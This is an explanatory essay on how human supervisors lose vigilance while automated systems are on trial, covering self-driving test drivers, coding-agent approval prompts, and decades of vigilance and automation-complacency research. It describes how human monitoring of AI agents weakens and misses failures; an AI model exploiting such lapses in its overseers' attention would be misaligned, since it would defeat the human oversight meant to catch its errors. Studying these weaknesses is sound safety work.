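# How human supervisors lose vigilance while an automated system is on trial

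## What a human supervisor is for while an automated system is on trial

Developers often put a new automated system to work before they trust it to work alone. During this supervised stage, a person called the monitor watches the system, ready to step in when it goes wrong. If the stage goes well, the developer or a regulator lets the system act with less supervision or none. Self-driving test cars go through a supervised stage on public roads, and AI agents that write software go through a less formal one. Both depend on the monitor's attention, which tends to fade when a system seldom fails.

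### A test car and a coding agent

To test a self-driving car, a company adds sensors and software to an ordinary vehicle and sends it into traffic with an employee behind the wheel. The software steers, brakes, changes lanes and stops at red lights, and the employee takes over only when something goes wrong. Uber was testing cars this way in Arizona when one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the employee's job. Uber required its operators to watch both the road and the system, to hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to take control in an emergency. They also had to report anything unusual. A tablet beside the wheel let them tag an odd manoeuvre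 or an equipment fault with one or two touches. After a takeover, it showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for behaviour that was merely strange.

The role has several names. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), from the engineering standards body SAE International, uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses "test driver". Its *Express Terms* (2026), the January 2026 text of the state's rules, defines this as a person in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises the vehicle and its automated system, and can take over the driving immediately. The rules, which the state adopted that April, make the supervised stage compulsory. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026),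 a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each phase of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

Test cars are easy to confuse with the assisted cars that people can buy. With driver assistance, such as lane-keeping combined with adaptive cruise control, the person remains the driver and must watch the road the whole time, however well the assistance works. Developers build an automated driving system to do all the driving within set limits, so the driver supervising a test car is a temporary safeguard whom they hope to remove.

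A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program built on a language model that carries out a programming task in many steps with little direction. Under Claude Code's original default, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent asks the user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. The user reads each request, called an approval prompt, and allows or refuses the proposed action.

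An agent at an approval prompt waits, and a failure goes ahead only if the user says yes, whereas a car keeps moving, so a test driver who does nothing lets the failure happen. That should make the user's job easier than the driver's, but the user is also less well placed to do it. A test driver has training and no other assignment, at least on paper. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user has to check each step for accuracy and safety while also wanting the agent to finish the task.

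The agent's trial has no fixed length either, because each user decides when to stop checking. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users move towards approving actions automatically but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic went on to replace the user's approval with an automatic check as the default on most plans.

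### Protection and evidence

The monitor in either case does two jobs at once. The first is to catch the system's failures before they do harm. The second is to supply evidence, because each intervention goes into a record that somebody later uses to decide how much independence the system should have. Industry guidance covers both jobs. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) gives the test driver two main functions, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. It also tells companies to train test drivers to document their concerns about safety and performance and to share them openly.

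California's rules show how directly the second job can depend on the first. A company that wants to test without a driver must report its supervised miles and the number of system failures in the previous year, and explain what led to each failure. The state counts a failure when a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably and the test driver takes over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* states explicitly that the requirement applies only where a test driver has stepped in, so a failure the driver does not notice need not be reported.

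An earlier version of the rules required a broader count of "disengagements", which included precautionary and routine switch-offs of the automated mode. The California DMV dropped that count, saying it gave no meaningful insight into safety and partly measured how cautious a company's drivers were. The complaint is fair, but the new count still depends on the driver's attention, and it leaves out precautionary takeovers, which at least showed that somebody was watching. Companies must also report collisions and hard braking, and those reports do not depend on the driver noticing anything. They are only a partial check on the rest of the record, because they cover only failures that end in a crash or a sudden stop.

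It helps to distinguish the system's failure rate from the monitor's miss rate. The failure rate is how often the system does something that needs human correction, per hour, mile or task. The miss rate is the share of those failures that the monitor does not catch in time. A recorded failure is one that enters the trial's record because the monitor caught it or it did visible harm.

Suppose a test car makes ten mistakes in 1,000 miles and its driver corrects eight of them. Of the two the driver misses, one ends in a scrape with a parked van. In the other, the car drifts towards a cyclist, who happens to turn off just then. The car's failure rate is ten per 1,000 miles and the driver's miss rate is 20 percent, but the record contains only nine failures, with no sign of the tenth. The unrecorded share may well be larger with a coding agent, since a bad change to a program can go weeks without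 any visible effect.

### What the stage takes for granted

A supervised stage works as intended only if the miss rate is low and stays about where it started.

The supervisor's miss rate has to be low to protect the public. Developers put unfinished systems on the road because they expect the supervisor to make up for what the system cannot yet do. The NTSB found that Uber's approach relied on an attentive operator who would recognise a hazard and take control in time. A supervisor who misses many hazards gives the public little protection from the unfinished system.

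The miss rate also needs to stay constant so that counts from different months can be compared. If a monitor misses a steady fifth of all failures, the record understates the problem but still shows whether the system is getting better, because each month's count is short by the same proportion. If the share of misses grows, a falling number of takeovers could mean a better system or a less watchful monitor. A mileage requirement also assumes a constant miss rate, since mile 49,000 counts as much as mile 10 whether or not the driver was watching as closely.

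There is some reason to doubt that a supervisor's miss rate is either low or constant. In a test by Anthropic that the vendor Hyrax describes on its blog, people reviewing a coding agent's commands blocked roughly 17 percent of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so the miss rate rose from about 83 percent to 95 percent. This is a second-hand account of one test with one tool, and its figures can't be applied to test drivers.

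The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a car industry group, also warns that as failures become rarer, test drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches, and that repeated success does not reduce the need for vigilance. Part of its answer is to choose drivers who are not "naively confident" in the technology and who expect it to fail, but they have to keep that expectation even as each uneventful week makes it less accurate.

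The central problem with supervised stages is that a system earns independence by failing rarely, but the more rarely it fails, the less closely people tend to watch it. Attention is therefore likely to be weakest late in the trial, when the record looks best and the decision about independence is near. The trial then offers less protection, because the monitor no longer expects the failures that remain. It also provides weaker evidence, because a quiet record may mean that the system rarely failed or that the monitor missed many failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. The rate could be that high because the agent almost always proposes something harmless, or because users have stopped reading the prompts.

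### Four ways to miss a failure

When a monitor misses something, people tend to say that he or she "wasn't paying attention". That covers at least four different things.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals during a single watch, usually within minutes to an hour. It has little to do with trust. Someone who knows nothing of the system's history can show it on the first day, even while looking straight at where the signal appears.

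Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than is warranted, typically because it has seldom failed. It can build up over weeks. A complacent supervisor may be rested and only ten minutes into a shift, yet check little because checking has turned up nothing for a month. The NTSB reviewed earlier research that had found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and in the grounding of a passenger ship. According to its summary, better automation makes complacency more likely, and so makes the operator more likely to miss a failure.

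Deliberate distraction is choosing to do something else while the agent runs, such as watching a video on a phone or answering email. The supervisor stops watching the agent altogether, and so can miss even an obvious failure.

A monitor may also be fatigued from lack of sleep, which has nothing to do with how the system has behaved. Investigators can check for this separately. The NTSB reconstructed how much opportunity the Tempe operator had had to sleep in the days before the crash, and it ruled fatigue out. The phrase "approval fatigue" is confusing here because the users it describes may have slept well. Anthropic uses it for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve after a lot of clicking, which is closer to a mixture of vigilance decrement and complacency.

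These distinctions affect which remedies work. Shorter watches should help against vigilance decrement, but a complacent supervisor will be just as complacent at the start of the next watch. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can detect phone use, but it will have more trouble detecting a driver who looks at the road without taking anything in. Rules on working hours address lack of sleep but do little about the other problems.

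An attentive monitor can also miss failures, particularly with software. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and experienced developers who cope by assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Such users may be alert and conscientious and still approve a mistake because they lack the time or understanding to catch it, so more vigilance would not help them much.

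The four causes can also worsen one another. A tired monitor starts a watch with less attention to lose. An uneventful watch is dull, which makes the phone more tempting. A monitor who looks at the phone for a week without consequence may come to believe that the system does not need watching, and so grow complacent. The NTSB linked complacency to distraction in the Tempe case when it called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This link is plausible but hard to establish for any one person. People also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars, so a video of a monitor looking down does not prove that the system's good record was the reason.

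## Experiments on long watches, from 1948

The study of fading attention began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching a screen for small blips that might be German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies' volume *Workload Transition*, describes these operators as highly trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists in Italy, Spain and Argentina, the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why this happened and how long a shift should last.

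### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth reduced the job to its dullest part. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes volunteers watching a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report the double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, while Shalev reports 12 in 20 minutes. Either way, at most one step in a hundred was a double jump.

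Over a two-hour watch, Mackworth's volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second, 27 percent in the third and 28 percent in the fourth. Most of the decline came in the first hour. The National Academies chapter cites later experiments in which the decline came even sooner and was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

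Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the fall in performance. Volunteers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour on watch recovered fully. Others kept watch while waiting for a telephone message. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a message came after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

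It isn't clear whether the encouragement or the ringing telephone revived the volunteers. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption in their history of the field, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). They add that feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The decrement is well known, but its size is uncertain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Mackworth's pointer moved, so on this account some of the decline he found had little to do with attention. Teichner also harshly criticized the experiments because most gave people too little practice and few established how well the same people could detect the signal when fresh.

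The clock test is also hard to apply to a supervised stage because Mackworth gave people many signals to find. Most experimenters used high signal rates because they needed several signals in each period to calculate a percentage. Someone supervising a good system may wait days for one failure. Loeb and Binford (1970) came closer to that situation by giving listeners only one signal to detect in each one-hour session. Fewer listeners caught it when it came late in the hour. Each session yields only one hit or miss, so such an experiment needs many sessions to establish anything. But it shows that the decline can happen without earlier signals to tire of.

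### Weaker perception or greater reluctance

A person can miss a signal because they barely perceived it, or because they perceived something but decided it was nothing. Around 1960, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to long watches, which gave them a way to tell these two causes apart.

A test driver, for example, judges moment by moment whether the car is handling the road properly. The theory treats the driver's impression of trouble at each moment as a single number. Failures tend to produce higher numbers than normal driving, but the two overlap, because a shadow can look alarming and a real failure can look ordinary for a second or two. So the driver needs a cut-off, and steps in whenever the number exceeds it.

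Stepping in during a failure is a hit, and doing nothing is a miss. Stepping in when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and leaving the car alone then is a correct rejection. How often each happens depends on two quantities:

- Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from a failure and the average impression from normal driving, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that failures are easier to tell apart from normal driving.
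- The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages. At c = 0 the driver leans neither way. A positive c means that the driver wants stronger evidence before acting.

With d′ = 3 and c = 0, for example, the driver catches 93 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 7 percent of normal moments. If c rises to 1, the driver catches only 69 percent, but false alarms drop below 1 percent.

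When a driver's hits fall, the change in false alarms indicates why. False alarms rise if perception has weakened and the cut-off for acting has stayed the same, and they fall if the driver has become more reluctant to act.

The first researchers to use this method on long watches got conflicting results. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a rising criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman (1979), whose experiments Klein and Feltmate describe in detail, showed how both findings could be right.

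Parasuraman's volunteers listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks. Some listened for a tone buried in a burst of noise. Others heard a series of tones and listened for one that was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the usual one. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and at both rates about one in 15 was a target. After every sound the listeners rated their confidence, which allowed Parasuraman to estimate their sensitivity separately from their willingness to report a target.

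Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, so the listeners became more reluctant to report a signal, whatever the task. Sensitivity fell only when they had to compare tones from memory at the faster rate. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only in the task that required comparison with a remembered standard.

Researchers have argued about the loss of sensitivity ever since. See and colleagues (1995) analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many outside Parasuraman's combination. Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that many of these declines could be artefacts. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so when they become more reluctant to report a signal, their false alarm rate can barely fall. Only their hit rate drops, and the standard calculation then shows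 a loss of sensitivity even if their perception is unchanged.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words. One group's list also included animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the growing reluctance to respond remained. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think that rejecting a loss of sensitivity in all long watches goes too far. Critics have also objected that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older literature.

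A newer method varies the strength of the signal and tracks how detection changes. It also picks up lapses, periods when a person doesn't respond even to an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method and found that over a watch, sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies with the same method found only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. So there is strong evidence that people become more reluctant to report a signal, but weaker evidence, which depends on the task, that they see or hear less well.

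### How a better record produces misses

Reluctance to report a failure can be sensible. If failures are rare, a faint impression of trouble is probably a false alarm, so an observer should usually ignore it. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate how often an observer who does this will miss a real failure.

Let p be the signal probability, here the chance that any one moment contains a failure. Before looking, the odds of a failure are p/(1 − p). An impression of strength x, counted from the midpoint between the two averages, multiplies those odds by e^(d′x), if both kinds of impression follow a normal distribution with the same spread. When misses and false alarms cost the same, the observer should act as soon as the resulting odds pass even. This gives the best criterion:

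c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

For d′ = 3 and p = 0.1, c is 0.73 and the hit rate is about 78 percent. If the system improves until p = 0.01, c rises to 1.53 and the hit rate drops to 49 percent. At p = 0.001, c is 2.30 and the observer catches only 21 percent of failures. In this example, the observer misses a larger share of failures because the system has improved, not because the observer is tired or distracted or the failures are harder to see.

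The number of misses still falls as the system improves, because there are fewer failures to miss. In 10,000 moments, the observer would miss about 220 of 1,000 failures at p = 0.1, and about 8 of 10 at p = 0.001, so the public is better off with the better system. But the number of failures the observer catches falls from about 780 to 2. Judged by recorded catches, the system would seem to have improved nearly 370-fold, when it had actually improved 100-fold.

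Equal costs are unrealistic for a test car, where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm may mean only some needless braking. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, gives the general rule, which also takes account of what each outcome is worth. In the simplest case, where only errors carry a cost, a miss that costs k times as much as a false alarm changes the formula to c = ln((1 − p)/(kp))/d′. The hit rates for d′ = 3 become:

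| Signal probability | Equal costs | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 77% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 21% | 49% | 77% |

Increasing the penalty for a miss tenfold almost exactly offsets a tenfold fall in signal probability. A high penalty can therefore keep a monitor's hit rate up, but any fixed penalty will eventually be too small if the system keeps improving. The extra hits also bring more false alarms. With p = 0.001 and misses penalized 100 times as heavily, the observer raises about 12 false alarms in every 1,000 moments and catches, on average, less than one real failure. A driver who stepped in that often would look nervous, and might well start to hold back.

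The calculation describes an ideal observer, and real people may differ from it in either direction. Teichner objected that the theory assumes exact knowledge of the signal probability, which volunteers in these experiments had little chance to acquire. He also thought false alarms were too rare in most vigilance studies for the method to be useful. Both are good reasons not to read the percentages in the table as forecasts for a real test driver, although the direction of the effect has better support.

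Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in 2 to 36 percent of rows, depending on the condition. When larger discs were rarer, people reported fewer of them and raised fewer false alarms, consistent with a stricter criterion for reporting. The criterion also became stricter over the session, more so when larger discs were rare, while overall sensitivity stayed level.

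Part of the vigilance decrement may come from changing expectations rather than fading attention. Volunteers usually practise with many signals close together, so they start the watch expecting too many and adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found that people began by reporting more signals than there were, and that their reports fell towards the true number over the session.

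*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more signals, whether these were then common or rare. A supervisor who started while the system was failing often might likewise stay alert for a while after it improved, although nobody in those experiments was supervising an automated system.

Monitors outside the laboratory have the added problem that nobody tells them the true signal probability. Gawron describes what psychologists call the vicious circle hypothesis, in which observers estimate how common signals are from how often they have reported one. A cautious observer misses some weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. Feedback would break the circle, but on the road a missed failure that does no visible harm feels the same as nothing going wrong.

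### Rare targets in visual search

The best-known evidence on signal probability comes from people who search pictures, as airport screeners and radiologists do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

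That is a smaller rise than the formula gives for an ideal observer with d′ = 3 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. That observer's miss rate would rise from 7 percent to 51 percent. People seem to adjust to rarity less than the ideal observer does, so in this case they avoid some misses.

Haste caused part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer and found that most of the extra misses disappeared. People who have pressed "no" many times in a row sometimes press it again before they have taken in what they saw. Wolfe's group later found that with harder, more realistic baggage images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves, so haste can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter a good deal to someone clicking through a coding agent's approval prompts.

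Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the regular workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a separate batch, in which half the cases were cancer, they missed 12 percent. The radiologists were trained and knew that a miss could harm a patient, so expertise and high stakes evidently don't cancel the effect of rarity.

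People searching images decide when to stop looking at each one, and they tend to give up sooner when targets are rare. A test driver can't finish with a stretch of road early in the same way, but can look at it less carefully.

### Why detection falls during a watch

Learning how rare the signals are can explain why people become reluctant to report them, but not why people have lapses or sometimes become less sensitive to the signals. Psychologists have three main explanations for these other two effects.

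#### Depleted resources

The most popular account treats attention as a limited supply that watching uses up faster than the observer can replace it. People find even undemanding tasks, such as staring at a pointer, hard work. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) gave volunteers two kinds of watch and measured their workload and stress with questionnaires. In the traditional kind, people press a button for the rare signal. In the other, designed to make responding mindless, they press for everything except the signal. Detection fell in both, and the volunteers found both demanding and stressful. Warm, Dember and Hancock, quoted by Gawron, called vigilance tasks "exacting, capacity-draining assignments" and dismissed underload as a myth.

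Detection falls more steeply when harmless events come faster, even when the chance that any one event is a signal stays the same. This finding also supports this account, because more events require more judgements and so more work.

The telephone message in Mackworth's experiment is harder for resource depletion theory to explain. If an hour's watch had depleted the volunteers' attention, it is odd that a short call could restore so much of it. Supporters can reply that the call drew out a reserve, but they then need an independent measure of how much is left. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) makes a related criticism, that resource depletion gives "at best a qualitative and vague model" of the decline in vigilance.

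#### Underload and mind-wandering

The opposite view is that watching is too undemanding, so people become drowsy or start thinking about something else. Robertson and colleagues (1997) tested this with a task in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The repetition encourages them to respond without thinking, and they sometimes press the key for the 3. People who did this more often also reported more absent-minded mistakes in daily life. The lapses in recent experiments fit this view well, since someone lost in thought can miss even an obvious signal.

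Evidence on arousal supports the same conclusion. Gawron reviews studies in which caffeine, nicotine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all reduced the decrement. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline in people who spent hours watching complicated displays with 6 to 36 signal sources, although these people still missed many signals.

The workload ratings are evidence against simple boredom as the cause, although a task can be both boring and exhausting. Mind-wandering also seems an unlikely cause of a similar decline in jumping spiders. Klein and Feltmate report a 2019 experiment in which the spiders' detections fell from 57 to 40 percent over about 12 minutes, roughly as people's do.

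#### The rising cost of doing nothing else

A third explanation is that inattention is a choice, though not always a conscious one. Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing. As a watch goes on without result, watching seems less worthwhile and other activities, including just thinking, seem more worthwhile. On this account, the observer has not used up any mental resource and could do better if there were a reason to.

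This explanation fits the improvement after the telephone message better than depletion does. It also helps explain why feedback reduces the decrement, since feedback gives the observer some reward for watching. Jerison and Pickett had suggested something similar in 1963, when they described vigilance as a series of decisions about whether to look at the display.

The wartime record doesn't fit this view well. Radar operators over the Bay of Biscay had an excellent reason to keep watching, because the submarines they missed went on to attack Allied ships, but they still missed them. Telling Mackworth's volunteers that an aircraft was in danger didn't help either. A defender could reply that the value of watching depends on what an observer expects to find in the next minute, which is very little after an hour of empty screen. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone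 measures the expectation separately.

#### Where the dispute stands

Neither of the two reviews from 2025 favours one theory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds no unified theory that covers the different forms the decline takes. Klein and Feltmate doubt that there will ever be a single explanation. They think each theory is partly right and that several causes often operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. They also suspect that researchers have slowed progress by habitually testing one favourite theory at a time.

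The disagreement over whether watching drains people or bores them matters when an employer considers giving someone on watch extra work. If watching drains them, extra work should make them worse, but if it bores them, some extra work might keep them alert. The experiments support both answers. Adams's complicated displays almost removed the decline, whereas Jerison found that people watching three displays at once got worse from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues later reported that extra mental work helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance drops and the decline returns.

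## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation, 1983 to 2007

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had no reason to trust or distrust the pointer they were watching, people supervising an automated system have reason to trust it because they mostly see it work correctly. In the 1980s, as computers took over routine control in factories and cockpits, psychologists began to ask whether this experience makes people worse at noticing when the automation fails.

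### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known statement of the problem. It is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate a process because they think its human operator is unreliable, but then leave that operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator still has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail, and these hard parts of the job become harder once the easy parts are automated.

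Bainbridge thought people were especially badly suited to monitoring. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities this way, and said an automatic alarm should do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch equipment closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

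Even an attentive operator may fail to detect a problem. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer considers more variables and decides faster, the operator cannot verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a driver using cruise control may not notice a dragging brake because the car holds its speed until the engine can no longer overcome the brake.

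Operators who only watch also get out of practice. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time, and usually takes over when something unusual is happening. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

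One proposed remedy was to give operators more to detect. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it.

Bainbridge's paper presents an argument, and its evidence on monitoring came from experiments without automation. Her claim that sustained attention is "impossible" is too strong even for those experiments, since Mackworth's volunteers still reported most of the double jumps in their last half-hour. She cited no experiment for her claim that people watch an automated system less when it has a good record. To test that claim, researchers had to compare how well people catch the same problems with and without an automated system that usually catches them first.

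### An early test that found no complacency

The US Federal Aviation Administration made this comparison because it planned to have computers warn air traffic controllers about possible collisions and worried that controllers would come to rely on the warnings. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested 40 university students at a simulated radar screen for two hours each.

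The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, with a small block of text giving each aircraft's altitude and speed. The students had 90 seconds to spot each pair of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half the students had no help, while the other half had a computer aid that alerted them to 22 of the session's 24 pairs. The aid missed one pair in the first half-hour and one near the end.

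Thackray and Touchstone expected the students with the aid to miss more of these pairs, especially late in the session. But the aided students caught 35 of 40 (two for each of 20 students), and the unaided students caught 36 of 40. The aided students took an average of 28 seconds to notice the first failure, compared with 14 seconds for the unaided students. For the second failure, the averages were about the same, at 26 and 24 seconds.

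The researchers suggested that their instructions explained the result. They had told the aided students that an important part of their task was to back up the computer, and students in their earlier studies had tended to take the role of controller seriously. Afterwards, both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness.

The first failure may have helped too. Every aided student caught it, so they had all seen the aid miss something before it failed again, which would explain why they were slow only once.

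The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. All the misses came in the last half-hour, when the aided students missed 5 of 20 pairs and the unaided students missed 4. Even if the aided students had missed 10 of those 20, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Thackray and Touchstone themselves cautioned that a proper answer might need long field studies in which researchers introduced occasional failures under realistic conditions.

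### Three tasks at once

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America suspected that people neglect automation mainly when they have other tasks, as pilots do. They tested this in two experiments with 40 people in total, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). The team had already described the first experiment, with 24 people, in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992).

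#### The set-up

Volunteers did three tasks, loosely based on flying an aircraft, on one computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. They switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges and had to press a key if a pointer left its normal range.

After the volunteers had practised all three tasks, the researchers automated the gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the malfunction within four seconds. Sometimes the automation failed and a green light marked "OK" stayed on. The volunteer then had ten seconds to notice the malfunction from the pointer and press the key. If the volunteer missed it, the gauge went back to normal by itself, with no sign that anything had been missed.

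The researchers set the automation to correct either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent, high reliability) or 9 of them (56.25 percent, low reliability). For half the volunteers, reliability stayed constant, high for some and low for others. For the rest, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Each volunteer did four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the researchers turned the automation off without warning to simulate a complete breakdown.

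The experimenters expected automation with constant reliability to produce more complacency than automation whose reliability varied. The psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first encounter it, and that the idea becomes harder to change if the device behaves the same way each time. Varying the reliability should therefore keep people from settling on such an idea.

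#### The result

Volunteers whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 percent of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. When the automation broke down completely, the constant group's monitoring improved but did not catch up with the variable group's within 20 minutes.

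The design rules out several simple explanations. Both groups met the same number of failures on average, about 45 per person before the breakdown. They had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand, and they responded equally fast when they noticed a failure. The two groups also did about equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group did not neglect those tasks to watch the gauges.

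A 33 percent detection rate undoes much of the benefit of better automation. The table shows the share of all malfunctions that the computer and the person would correct together at each level of reliability, if the person caught malfunctions at either group's average rate.

| Automation corrects | Person catches 33% of the rest | Person catches 82% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 16 malfunctions | 71% | 92% |
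| 14 of 16 malfunctions | 92% | 98% |

On these figures, an alert person with the poor automation does as well as a complacent person with the good automation. A developer who counted only the undetected malfunctions could not tell the two cases apart.

Among the volunteers with constant automation, those whose system was 87.5 percent reliable did not differ significantly in monitoring performance from those whose system was 56.25 percent reliable. Researchers sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that people monitor a more reliable system less well, but it did not show this. The result surprised Parasuraman and his colleagues. It also conflicts with the signal detection account, which predicts that people who met only two failures every ten minutes would miss a larger share than those who met seven. But each subgroup had only a handful of people, so a real difference could easily have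 gone unnoticed.

The changes developers keep making to a system on trial may not keep its monitor alert, because they are much less noticeable than the changes in this experiment. Volunteers in the variable group faced seven failures in one ten-minute block and two in the next. A monitor whose system goes from one failure a week to one a fortnight would hardly notice the difference, so the automation is in practice constant.

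#### Watching with nothing else to do

In the second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the gauges. They caught nearly all of the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So a steady record and the dullness of watching gauges were not enough to cause the misses unless the volunteers also had something else to attend to.

This seems to contradict the clock test, in which people with nothing else to do still missed more and more signals, but the tasks were very different. A double jump lasted about a second, while a gauge stayed out of range for ten seconds. The automation also failed at least every few minutes, so the volunteers never waited long for something to do.

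The researchers' instructions may account for part of the poor performance with three tasks. The researchers told the volunteers to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Volunteers who neglected the gauges were following the first instruction but not the second. All the volunteers received the same instructions, so these cannot explain the gap between the groups, but they might help explain why the constant group did so badly. Thackray and Touchstone had stressed the backup role and found no complacency.

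#### Reporting odd behaviour

The Navy report also describes an experiment relevant to the monitor's second job, supplying evidence. The automation took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and the researchers occasionally made it behave slightly oddly, such as by letting a target drift slowly or switching a pump off late. The volunteers could not intervene, but they were supposed to note anything odd and report it afterwards. The researchers did not ask for a report after every block, to discourage people from hunting for oddities.

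The volunteers reported half of the oddities when the joystick task was automated, 40 percent for the gauges and a quarter for the fuel. They may have noticed others and forgotten them before the end of the block, but those would still be missing from the record. Developers who rely on monitors to report strange but harmless behaviour can expect large gaps, at least when the monitors are busy.

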